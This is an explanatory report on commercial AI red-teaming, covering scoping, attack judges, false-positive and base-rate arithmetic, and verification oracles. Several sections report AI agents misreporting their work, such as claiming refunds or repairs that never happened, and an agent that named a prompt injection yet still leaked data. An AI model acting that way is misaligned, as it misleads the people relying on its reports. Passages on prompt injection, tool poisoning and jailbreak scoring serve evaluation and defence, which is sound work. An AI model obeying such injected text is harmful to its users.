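# Third-party AI red-teaming services: what their findings, false-positive rates and certificates can show

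## What these services sell and how a test runs

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with permission, to find ways to make it misbehave. The name comes from American war games, which pitted "blue teams" against enemy "red teams". People in computer security adopted the term for exercises in which hired hackers imitate real intruders. Companies that run a chatbot, or an AI agent that can send email and change records, now pay outsiders to attack it and report the failures they find.

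A red team tests a target system, which can be a language model alone or the model together with the instructions, filters, documents, tools and permissions its operator has added. After a workshop on AI testing, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) noted that most exercises test only the model, though many of the harms people worry about depend on the system around it.

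A finding is one reported weakness together with the evidence for it. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successes. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, defines the rate as the proportion of all prompts that get the model to produce a specified harm. Other testers count goals instead, which can give a very different rate. Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of 40 goals, and 12 of the 200 attempts succeed, spread over 6 goals. The rate is 6% by attempt and 15% by goal.

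Judges produce both false positives and false negatives. A false positive is a failed attack reported as a success. A false negative is a real success or weakness that the test misses or reports as absent. A test can produce false negatives even with an accurate judge, if nobody tries the attack that would have worked.

### Who does the testing

Some providers are consultancies whose staff test by hand. TrustedSec, an American security firm, describes the method of its *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* as "primarily manual". Its testers work out what inputs the model relies on, then probe the web application around it for leaks and for actions the application should not allow. The client gets a list of technical findings and a separate list of root causes, on the theory that fixing a cause is more useful than patching its symptoms.

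Automated platforms replace most of that labour with software. Promptfoo is an open-source tool that OpenAI bought in March 2026. In *Promptfoo*, a guide for developers, Kim counts 155 attack plugins in the tool and explains how to add them to a product's build pipeline so that the attacks run again as the product changes. Promptfoo itself presents such regular testing as a complement to less frequent penetration tests by outsiders.

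Crowdsourced programmes pay outside researchers by result. HackerOne picks testers from a pool of over a thousand researchers, gives them 15 or 30 days, and suggests minimum bounties from $200 for a minor finding to $5,000 for a critical one, according to its *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*. IBM offered up to $100,000 in total for attacks on its Granite models, according to IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*. It launched the programme with its protective filter switched on, so researchers were testing the model and filter together. Because bounties reward successes, these programmes naturally produce a list of findings, and a success rate can't be calculated unless someone also logs the failed attempts.

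Non-profit and state evaluators mostly test the models that other companies build their products on. FAR.AI, a non-profit, does pre-deployment testing and consulting for leading developers. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute had evaluated over 30 models by the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then, it had shared its results mainly with government and the companies concerned. The UK government said that every system the institute tested remained open to some form of bypass.

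UK AISI also measures what models can do. In a July 2026 assessment, it and its American counterpart examined the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. CSET observed that people often use "red teaming" both for testing how dangerous a model's abilities are and for testing how well its safeguards hold, although these are separate questions.

### One engagement, from scoping to retest

Guides divide red-teaming into different numbers of stages. AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has three, Ofcom's paper has four, and a manual from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has eight. All three follow much the same sequence.

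A hypothetical company has a chatbot that answers employees' questions from internal documents. For each question, software searches the company's files and pastes the most relevant passages into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some of the files contain salaries, and the company wants to know whether an ordinary employee could access them.

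A test begins with scoping. HackerOne allows about a week to settle which components the testers may touch, then holds a workshop that turns the client's "nightmare scenarios" into a test plan with success criteria. If the plan leaves out a weak point, the test will produce a false negative, however good the later work is. CSET compares this to a bank that must choose between testing its locks and testing whether a stranger can win over its staff. Lockpicks help with the first test but hinder the second, and a bank that brings the wrong tools may come away with a false sense of security. Loosely worded criteria also lead to false positives. The criterion "reveals salary data", for example, doesn't specify whether it counts when an employee gets the chatbot to show her own salary.

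Next, the testers assemble attacks. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends starting from an existing collection and tailoring it to the system's sensitive data and capabilities. In a fictional exercise that Ofcom costed, a team writes prompts by hand and uses a language model to vary them until there are 10,000. Public attack collections become outdated once models have learned in training to resist them, a problem the consultancy ControlPlane calls "dataset rot". A chatbot that withstands 10,000 variations on old attacks may therefore still fail against a new one.

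A test can mislead if its attacks don't reach the model as they would in production. If the testers send their prompts straight to the model, they may report successes that the company's filters would have blocked, which are false positives for the deployed chatbot. OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends sending attacks through the same filters as in production, under the same configuration. It also recommends that testers plant hostile text in a document, load the document the way a real one would arrive, and confirm that the search retrieves it before they check whether the model obeys it. Otherwise, they could conclude that the model resisted text it never received.

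Permissions need a separate check. Under the guide, testers query the search index directly with different users' credentials. They count it as a failure if restricted passages come back, even if the model then declines to use them. Tools don't always test this layer. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that in tests built on PyRIT, an open-source attack framework, roles and permissions are simulated, not enforced by the system. Such tests provide little evidence about whether the salary files are locked.

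The service then judges the chatbot's answers. The simplest method is to run an automatic check for each attack, such as searching the answer for a known salary figure. That search misses a salary written out in words, but a looser check that accepts anything resembling a salary will count figures the model made up. When pattern matching isn't enough, a second model or a person has to read the answer. Classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) both flag harmless content and miss harmful content. One developer told Ofcom that its own classifier had flagged pictures of belly buttons as sexual. Ofcom's separate research on hate speech found that one popular tool misjudged 87% of the real hate speech in a test set.

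Human review catches some of the judge's errors. Reviewers normally read only the attacks that the judge marked as successes, to confirm them and rate the harm, so they remove false positives but miss false negatives. They seldom have time to read everything. Ofcom's fictional exercise takes 143 person-days, of which 30 go on analysis, and reading all 10,000 outputs in that time would mean more than 300 per person per day. Reviewers would also tire, since one of Ofcom's interviewees put the "saturation point" at about 20 hours of reviewing.

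The report should give steps for reproducing each finding, how often the attack worked when repeated, and which threats or document sources nobody tested. OWASP AI Exchange classes an untested route into the system as a finding, because readers will otherwise assume the route is safe. Clients also need to judge severity for themselves. HackerOne's example table rates retrieving non-public documents without altering them as medium severity, worth $1,500, but for a company that most fears a salary leak, that could be the worst result in the report.

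Last, the company makes changes and the testers try again. HackerOne warns that many AI safety problems need something like retraining the model, so a quick retest is often impossible. A quick retest can also mislead. If the company has only blocked the exact prompts in the report, replaying them will make the problem look fixed when it isn't. An attack that worked only one time in five may also fail in the retest even if nothing has been fixed. Ofcom cites a 2023 exercise by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, in which OpenAI's and Google's chatbots produced false narratives at the same rate as before, five months after the companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards.

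### Why it is not quite a penetration test

In an ordinary penetration test, hired testers try to break into a network or an application. An exploit that works once will usually work again, and success is rarely in dispute because it is clear whether the tester has gained access to, say, the administrator's account.

A language model can refuse an input on Monday and leak information in response to the same input on Tuesday, so testers have to state how often an attack works, not merely that it did. NVISO, a penetration-testing firm, concluded that testers must set bounds on a system's behaviour because they cannot specify its exact output. Testers also often have to interpret whether an attack succeeded. If a customer talks a car dealer's chatbot into quoting a price, the harm depends on whether the quote binds the dealer, which is a legal question. Some testers use more grades than a plain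 yes or no. Ofcom reports that the safety company ActiveFence has used a five-point scale with a separate grade for nonsense answers, on the reasoning that a model that fails to recognise a dangerous request may comply once it becomes more capable.

The two trades overlap, though, and a buyer who commissions only prompt-writing can miss ordinary security holes. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform in February 2026 in under two hours, exposing 46.5 million chat messages. The agent used SQL injection, a decades-old method of entering database commands into an input field. Testers who only chatted with the platform's model would probably have missed the flaw.

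### OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor

On 4 February 2026, OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, a guide for buyers facing many kinds of seller. It is meant to help them tell serious adversarial testing from "jailbreak-only" offerings. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to drop its safety rules.

The criteria divide systems into simple ones that produce text, such as customer chatbots, internal assistants and document search, and advanced ones that act by calling tools, keeping memory between sessions or passing work to other agents. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, a vendor testing simple systems should be able to run attacks over many turns of conversation and attack the retrieval step. For advanced systems, it should also test whether an ordinary user can manipulate an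 agent into using an administrator's tools, and whether one agent can contaminate another.

OWASP's warning signs include a stock library of jailbreaks passed off as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests of an agent that look only at what it writes and ignore what it does. OWASP also warns against scores that come without explaining how the vendor calculated severity or how anyone could reproduce the result. Help Net Security's favourable signs include novel findings from custom tests, human verification of serious findings, and straight answers about who will see the client's data.

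usd's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026) offers a penetration-testing firm's view of all this. The firm considers the split too coarse, since a "simple" chatbot may handle sensitive data or call internal systems, and the invented salary chatbot bears it out. It also thinks OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence. That is what a firm selling expert labour would be expected to think, but its further complaint, that the guide neglects the web applications and servers around the model, looks right in light of the McKinsey break-in.

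The metrics that Help Net Security lists from the vendor criteria, such as jailbreak success rate, leakage severity and unsafe tool calls, all measure the system under test, not how often the tester is wrong. OWASP's later *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* includes the false-positive rate and recall (the share of real successes that a test catches), according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to it. A buyer working from the vendor criteria would have to think to ask for these two metrics.

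What the buyer gets at the end usually boils down to one of four sentences, and each leaves something to ask.

- "We found X." Who or what decided that the attack had succeeded, and would it succeed again?
- "We found nothing." Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, as CSET put it, but cannot guarantee that none does. Would this test have caught one?
- "Our false-positive rate is Y." Is that a share of the failed attacks or of the reported findings, and who checked?
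- "Certified." Did the certifier examine the product, the people who built it or the company's paperwork, and against what standard?

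## How a tool decides that an attack succeeded

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for an advertisement that persuades children to eat laundry detergent. The chatbot instead warns parents to keep detergent packets away from children and to get medical help if a child swallows one. The attack has failed, but *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) shows that a common kind of judge records this reply as a success because it contains none of the stock phrases that the judge treats as signs of a refusal.

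A judge that compares the reply with the request should label the reply correctly. In the method that Davis and colleagues propose, a language model reads only the reply and infers what request it would answer. Here that would be something like "warn parents about detergent", which doesn't match the original request, so the attack counts as a failure. A judge that counted the same reply as a success would raise the attack success rate, even though the chatbot's behaviour was the same.

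### Judges that read the reply

The simplest judge searches only the model's reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help with that". Any reply without a listed phrase counts as a success, even gibberish. Davis and colleagues found that phrase matching got every reply wrong in a labelled set of incoherent replies. Word lists also miss real successes. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it marked a reply as safe even though the model said it was "able and willing to make unethical content".

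Some tools search for harmful wording instead, so they can mistake a refusal that repeats the request for a successful attack. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team tool that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

A trained classifier is a model tuned on labelled examples to judge whether an attack succeeded. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of attack tests, takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the model's reply, and returns yes or no. Other testers borrow classifiers built to detect toxic language. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that these can flag an offensive reply that never answers the request and miss a harmful answer written in neutral language.

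Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked the HarmBench classifier against human labels on 596 replies. It caught 97% of the harmful replies, and its precision, the share of flagged replies that were harmful, was 84%. The test favoured the classifier, because HarmBench's developers had assembled those replies to validate it. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tried it and three other safety judges on the output of real attacks and found accuracy only slightly better than chance. That test was unusually hard because, to save labour, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result shows that these classifiers are bad at catching another judge's false positives, but not that their accuracy would be close to chance over a whole test.

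A tester can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge, giving it the request and the reply and asking for a single verdict on whether the reply complies. Davis and colleagues describe a false positive in which a model was asked about secretly mining cryptocurrency on hacked devices. The model began its reply with "Certainly" but then explained how to investigate a breach of one's own wallet, and the judge counted the attack as a success. Brokman and colleagues found a false negative in which the reply contained both a refusal and an answer. The judge's explanation mentioned the harmful information but concluded that any refusal meant the attack had failed.

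The verdicts depend heavily on which model judges the replies. Gao gave the same 596 replies to three small language models, which caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. The attack success rate would be 45% as judged by people, 53% by the HarmBench classifier and 3% by the weakest language model. Gao did not tune the instructions, and larger models may well do better. Davis and colleagues found that the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge model. They reran the attack with each judge, so differences between runs may explain some of that range.

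A rubric breaks the verdict into steps. In StrongREJECT, a popular rubric, a language model first classifies the reply as a refusal or not, and a refusal scores zero. The model then rates any other reply for how specific and how convincing it is, and the ratings combine into a score between 0 and 1. The tester picks a cut-off above which the attack counts as a success. The rubric is meant to screen out replies that sound willing but contain nothing useful. If the judge model misclassifies a refusal at the first step, the refusal earns points. Davis and colleagues found that refusals scored about 0.3 on average with small judge models. A high cut-off causes false negatives. In *TRAP*, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) compared scoring methods on a set of replies, 46% of which people counted as successful attacks. A rubric requiring the maximum score of 10 flagged 23% of the replies, while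 a refusal-keyword rule flagged 79%.

The most elaborate text judges split the request into parts. JADES, for example, splits it into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the reply that bear on each, scores them on a five-level scale and adds up the weighted scores. The threshold between failure and success is 0.25. The weights can change the verdict. Suppose an attacker asks the salary chatbot for a colleague's department, job title, start date, manager and salary, and the judge weights all five equally. A reply that gives only the department and job title scores 0.4 and counts as a success, while one that gives only the salary scores 0.2 and counts as a failure, even though the salary is the leak the company feared.

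### What happened when researchers swapped Garak's judges

Garak is a widely used open-source scanner, a program that sends a stock of attacks to a model and scores the replies. Most of its built-in judges (82%) use rules such as phrase matching. In 2024, Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu labelled over a thousand replies by hand to check four scanners. They found error rates of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks, and Garak's was the highest.

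In a later Fujitsu study, *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of Garak's attack categories against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They repeated each scan three times and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompt and reply. They then scored the same pairs with Garak's default judges and with another language model, Grok 4.1, which followed a general rubric. Since the replies were identical, any difference in scores had to come from the judge.

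The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right, so Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 unstable categories and used its labels as the reference. Against these labels, Garak's judges were 72% accurate and Grok was 89% accurate. The gap was large in the category for generating malware, where Garak's judge scored 21% and Grok scored 95%, but Garak's judges did better in four categories. Replacing 17 of Garak's judges with Grok and keeping the rest gave the highest overall accuracy, about 90%. A majority vote of three language models scored 88%, slightly below Grok alone.

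The 89% therefore measures agreement with another language model, which may make some of the same mistakes as Grok. As a check, the paper's first author labelled 200 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. Of the 14 disagreements, ten were failed attacks that GPT-5.2 counted as successes, and four were successes it counted as failures. Seven of the ten came from two categories in which GPT-5.2 accepted a partial result as a complete one. If GPT-5.2 is wrong about 7% of the time, correcting its labels could shrink the 17-point gap between the judges by at most 14 points. The improvement is probably real, but labels from one person, who is also an author, are weak evidence of its exact size.

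Erez and colleagues also report that scores can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the judge, a figure they derive from how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. Two judges that disagree on 33% of replies can produce success rates at most 33 points apart, and the gap is smaller if their disagreements partly cancel out. The figure is therefore the most that swapping those two judges could change a score, not a statistical margin of error that applies to other Garak scores. Replacing Garak's own rules could change a score much more, given the 97% disagreement in one category. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that a change of judge can even reverse which of two models looks safer.

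### Six methods against human labels

Mu compared six judging methods with human labels: HarmBench, StrongREJECT, JADES, JailbreakBench, JailbreakRadar and JailMeter. JailbreakBench uses a model to give one overall verdict, JailbreakRadar uses it to check three criteria, and JailMeter uses it to extract the relevant passages and then judge them. Mu ran all but HarmBench on the same judge model so that differences would reflect the method. Mu chose an "uncensored" model because an ordinary one may refuse to process harmful text and return no verdict.

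The first test set had 400 pairs of requests and replies, including refusals. Judging from Mu's figures, just over half were successful attacks. JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly marked 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% accuracy and HarmBench 88.3%. JailbreakBench scored lowest on a measure that combines precision with the share of successful attacks caught.

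The second set had 330 replies, with plain refusals left out. People labelled 73 as successes and 257 as failures. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Mu reports.

| Method | Accuracy | Successes caught (of 73) | Failures wrongly flagged (of 257) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 67 | 10 (3.9%) | 87% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 65 | 15 (5.8%) | 81% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 55 | 30 (11.7%) | 65% |

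Although JailbreakBench's accuracy sounds respectable, about a third of the successes it reported were wrong. JADES's precision also fell, from about 95% on the first set to 87% on this one. The main cause is that the second set has three and a half failures for every success, so even a low error rate among failures produces many false positives relative to the real successes. The drop for JADES doesn't come from half-compliant replies being harder to judge than outright refusals, because it wrongly flagged a smaller share of failures here than on the first set. Removing refusals doesn't lower precision by itself either, because precision counts only flagged replies, and correctly rejected refusals aren't flagged.

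JADES came first on both sets, which is decent evidence for splitting up the request. The result calls for some caution because each set comes from a paper that also introduced one of the competing methods, and the set and that method may use the same definition of success. The replies are also all in English and come from older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

### How far people agree

These accuracy figures all measure agreement with human labels, which are assumed to be correct. Three people labelled each pair in Mu's first set, and their agreement was 0.823, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two people who labelled 80 replies for Gao agreed on 75. In two of the five disputed cases, a refusal at the start of the reply had misled one of them, which also causes errors in phrase lists. Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 of their hired labellers' verdicts and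 agreed with 95%.

People agree on whether an attack succeeded for roughly 95 replies in 100, so a vendor's claim that its judge is 99% accurate mostly reflects whose labels the vendor used. The usual remedy is a majority vote, which gives each reply one label but hides whether the vote was unanimous or split two to one.

Some disagreement comes from differing definitions of success. The labellers for Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if it did so only partially or its instructions would not work. StrongREJECT's rubric gives higher scores to replies that are specific and convincing. A vague, half-hearted answer could be a success under one standard and a failure under the other without either labeller making a mistake. Adding labellers won't resolve this, so the report needs to specify which standard applied. A buyer who cares only about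 usable instructions should give less weight to a success rate that includes unusable ones.

Agreement among automated judges is even weaker evidence. Schwinn and colleagues found that, for some kinds of request, their four judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

### Checking the event instead of the words

For some attacks, a tool can tell whether the attack succeeded without interpreting the reply. It uses an oracle, which is a yes-or-no check on records of what happened, such as tool calls, network traffic or the contents of a database.

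Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested whether malicious text in a tool's description could trick AI agents into leaking secrets. They ran a "canary" server in place of the attacker's and logged whatever it received. Across 12 agent frameworks, 18 models and 45 scenarios, they counted 2,113 successes, a rate of 22.9%. In 64.9% of these the agent only called the attacker's tool, in 23.0% it also contacted the server, and in 12.1% the server received the secret. Counting only received secrets would cut the success rate to about 2.8%. Both rates are useful, but only the lower one supports a claim that data leaked.

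Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attack in its text output as a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads) but still made the tool call that sent the data. A judge that read only the text could easily have recorded a refusal.

Conversely, an agent sometimes reports an action that never took place. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In some, an airline agent told the customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. Such claims made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tests, but only 3% in a telecom test where the simulated customer could check the result. Language-model judges were poor at spotting these false claims. The best set-up scored 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and confident closing language made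 the judges more likely to believe the agent had finished the job.

An agent can make a false report without intending to deceive. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as fixed after running a test that happened to succeed in the second before the fault came back. Checks of the final state caught all 11 false reports.

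In red teaming, both the target and the attacker can falsely claim that an attack succeeded. If a target replies "I have forwarded the file", the tester needs to check the outbox before reporting a leak. If the attacker is an AI agent, as in many automated services, its claim to have broken in also needs checking. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now cover false claims of success in the safety documents they publish with new models.

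Oracles can also give wrong results. One that monitors web traffic will miss a secret that leaves by email, and one that treats any contact with the canary server as a leak will count contacts that carried no data. Oracles are software, so they can also have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tested the checking code of an agent benchmark by planting seven kinds of defect in it. One kind, in which the check alters the system it is inspecting and doesn't restore it, reproduced a bug that had actually occurred in the benchmark.

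Many attacks on agents involve both actions and text, so a tester can combine automatic checks with a language model's judgment. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses yes-or-no checks for tool calls and sent emails. For free-text outcomes, its code extracts the relevant field, such as the body of an email to one recipient, and a language model answers one narrow question about it. The model answers three times, and the majority answer counts. Extracting the field keeps the rest of the conversation from affecting the model's answer. *LivePI* (2026) instead gives its judge the full record, including any evidence from automatic checks, and instructs it not to count an attack as successful merely because the hostile text appears in that record.

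An oracle can confirm that a chatbot posted a message, but not that the message is hate speech. That may depend on whom the message targets, whether it quotes a slur or endorses it, and where the writer draws the line between insult and hatred. Ofcom's hate-speech research suggests that automated classifiers are a weak substitute for an oracle here. A finding of hate speech has to rest on people applying a written definition, and readers need to see that definition, some of the disputed examples and how often the labellers disagreed.

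## What a stated false-positive rate means

A vendor that advertises a 2% false-positive rate might mean that its judge labels 2% of failed attacks as successes, or that 2% of the findings in its reports are wrong. These two rates can be very different. The judge in the example below has a false-positive rate of 2.3% in the first sense, yet in some tests three quarters of its findings would be wrong.

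At least four quantities go by the name "false-positive rate" or something close to it.

| Quantity | Formula | What it helps a buyer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | failed attacks reported as successes ÷ all failed attacks | how often the judge mistakes a failure for a success |
| False discovery rate | wrong findings ÷ all findings | how much of the report to believe |
| False alarms per scan | wrong findings ÷ number of scans | how much staff time will go on checking |
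| A runtime filter's rate of blocking harmless traffic | harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests | how often the filter will get in users' way |

The first two divide the same count of wrong findings by different totals. The third depends on the size of the scan, so a vendor can roughly halve it by running half as many attacks.

The fourth concerns a different product, a runtime filter, which screens live requests and blocks those that look like attacks, so its false positives affect ordinary users. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters of three cloud platforms in tests that ended before March 10, 2025. With every filter at its strictest setting, the platforms blocked 1, 6 and 131 of 1,000 harmless prompts at the input stage. In the same order, they caught 53%, 91% and 92%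 of 123 attack prompts. The first platform blocked the fewest harmless prompts but missed nearly half of the attacks. The third platform's false-positive rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts, because 95 of the 131 it blocked were maths questions. A homework service would probably see more wrongful blocking than a travel agent would. These figures don't show how accurate a red-team report is, even if the same company sells both products.

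### A worked example from FAR.AI

FAR.AI has published unusually full error figures for its own automated judge. The judge counts an attack as successful only if the reply passes three separate checks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). This strict rule should keep false positives low but allow more misses. FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 attempts by hand and found 354 failures and 246 successes. The judge wrongly flagged 8 of the failures as successes, a false-positive rate of 2.3%, and missed 58 of the successes, a false-negative rate of 23.6%.

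Suppose a tester uses this judge on 10,000 attempts, of which 1% truly succeed. The judge catches about 76 of the 100 successes and wrongly flags about 228 of the 9,900 failures (2.3%), so only a quarter of its 304 findings are real. If 20% of the attempts succeed, the judge catches 1,528 successes and wrongly flags 184 failures, so about nine findings in ten are real.

| True successes in 10,000 attempts | Successes caught | Failures wrongly flagged | False discovery rate | Reported ASR |
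|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 230 | 97% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 76 | 228 | 75% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 382 | 219 | 36% | 6.0% |
| 2,000 | 1,528 | 184 | 11% | 17.1% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but the base rate (how often attacks truly succeed) changes. A change in the base rate was also the main reason precision fell on Mu's second test set. A company with a well-defended system should therefore expect a larger share of its report to be wrong than a company with a weak system, even if the same tester uses the same judge for both.

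The effect appears in FAR.AI's labels. None of 200 randomly chosen attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had succeeded, but the judge flagged two as successes. In the 400 labelled attempts on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were much easier to break, 6 of the judge's 194 flags were wrong. The false discovery rate was 100% for the first pair of models and 3% for the second, even though the first pair had the lower false-positive rate (1.0% against 3.9%). Two flags are too few to estimate a false discovery rate, but the pattern matches the arithmetic.

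Repeated attempts raise the risk of a false positive, because many testers count a goal as achieved if the judge flags any one attempt at it. With a false-positive rate of 2.3% per attempt, 50 failed attempts at one goal would produce at least one wrong flag 69% of the time if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since the judge may repeatedly misclassify the same odd style of refusal, so the real figure is likely to be lower. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a real example, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest reported success rate of those tested, but the lowest after correction for wrong flags. FAR.AI's headline count is much less exposed to this problem because it includes a jailbreak only if it works on at least 75% of the goals in a domain.

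### Working back to the true success rate

If a tester knows a judge's error rates, simple algebra can recover an estimate of the true success rate. Call the true rate *a*. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of true successes that the judge catches, and FPR is its false-positive rate. Successes make up a share *a* of all attempts, and the judge flags TPR of them. Failures make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and the judge flags FPR of those. Adding the two gives the formula in *Comparison requires valid measurement*:

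expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

FAR.AI's judge misses 23.6% of positives, so its TPR is 0.764, and its FPR is 0.023. If the true rate *a* is 1%, the formula gives 0.764 × 0.01 + 0.023 × 0.99, or about 3.0%, which is three times the true rate. If *a* is 20%, it gives 17.1%, which is too low. The two kinds of error cancel out when *a* equals FPR ÷ (FPR + the share missed), which is about 9% for this judge. Its scores make a system look weaker than it is when the true rate is below 9%, and stronger when it is above.

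Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

A reported rate of 17.1% becomes (0.171 − 0.023) ÷ (0.764 − 0.023), or 20%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the test results and the judge's error rates.

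The correction works only if the judge flags successes more often than failures. If TPR equals FPR, the denominator is zero and the reported rate carries no information about the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the corrected rate is unstable when the two are close, because the formula divides any sampling error by a very small number.

Low scores are hard to correct even when the judge is fairly accurate. If FAR.AI's judge reported an ASR of 1.5%, the formula would give a negative success rate, which testers normally round up to zero. If the judge reported 0%, the result would also be zero, however many successes the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure in a customer-transaction agent, and concludes that a 0% score from such a judge sets no upper limit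 on the true rate unless people have also labelled some of the data.

Error rates are estimates. With 8 errors in 354 failures, the 95% confidence interval for FAR.AI's false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%. If the reported attack success rate is 3%, the corrected rate is about 2.5% at the bottom of that interval and zero at the top. Even with 600 careful labels, a buyer can't tell whether a reported 3% means a real weakness or none.

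The most serious failure comes from correcting results for one kind of attempt with error rates measured on another. Lee and colleagues' method allows the labelled sample and the test to have different shares of successes, but it requires the judge's error rates on successes and on failures to be the same in both. FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged 7.6% of failed attempts about chemical weapons and none of the 92 about cyberattacks. If it flagged 7.6% of attempts in a chemical-weapons test with no true successes, correcting that result with the overall false-positive rate of 2.3% would still give a success rate of about 7%.

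A judge's error rates can also differ between target systems, even when its overall accuracy is the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

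FAR.AI's error rates also depend on how it chose its sample. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it picked 400 attempts so that the judge had flagged about half of them. People judged 28% of the unflagged attempts to be successes. If the judge flagged only 30% of attempts in a full run against those models, the unflagged attempts would carry more weight. Based on the same labels, the judge would then miss about 40% of successes, not 24%, and its false-positive rate on those models would fall from 3.9% to about 1.8%. A vendor that labels a balanced sample should reweight the results before quoting them as rates for ordinary use.

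Some papers, including *A Coin Flip for Safety*, take a shortcut and multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, which is 1 minus the false discovery rate. This removes the wrong flags but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed, so in the 1% example it turns a reported 3.0% into 0.76%, below the true rate. It also requires a precision figure from a run with a similar base rate.

### "Zero false positives"

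Some vendors claim to have no false positives. One of the better-documented examples is XBOW, which builds AI agents to hack websites and other software with permission. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, XBOW researcher Dolan-Gavitt started from the base-rate problem: vulnerabilities are rare, so an agent will mostly report mistakes unless something very reliable checks its work.

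XBOW therefore relies on oracles, which are ordinary code that checks the evidence its agent supplies. The most reliable evidence is a canary, a random string, too long to guess, that the tester plants where an attacker should not be able to reach. If the agent returns the string, it must have got in. Dolan-Gavitt gave the example of an agent that claimed to have read a server's password file but, because of a quoting mistake in its command, had read the file on its own machine. A canary on the server would have exposed the error, since the agent's machine has no copy of the string.

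A canary proves that particular information crossed a particular boundary, so it is a good test for flaws that let an attacker read files, run commands on a server, query a database or reach an internal network. Testers can also plant canaries by hand in other users' private profiles or in pages reserved for administrators. For the salary chatbot, a tester could add a fictional employee to a restricted file, with a random code in the salary field. If the chatbot then shows that code to an ordinary employee, the tester can rule out that the model made the figure up.

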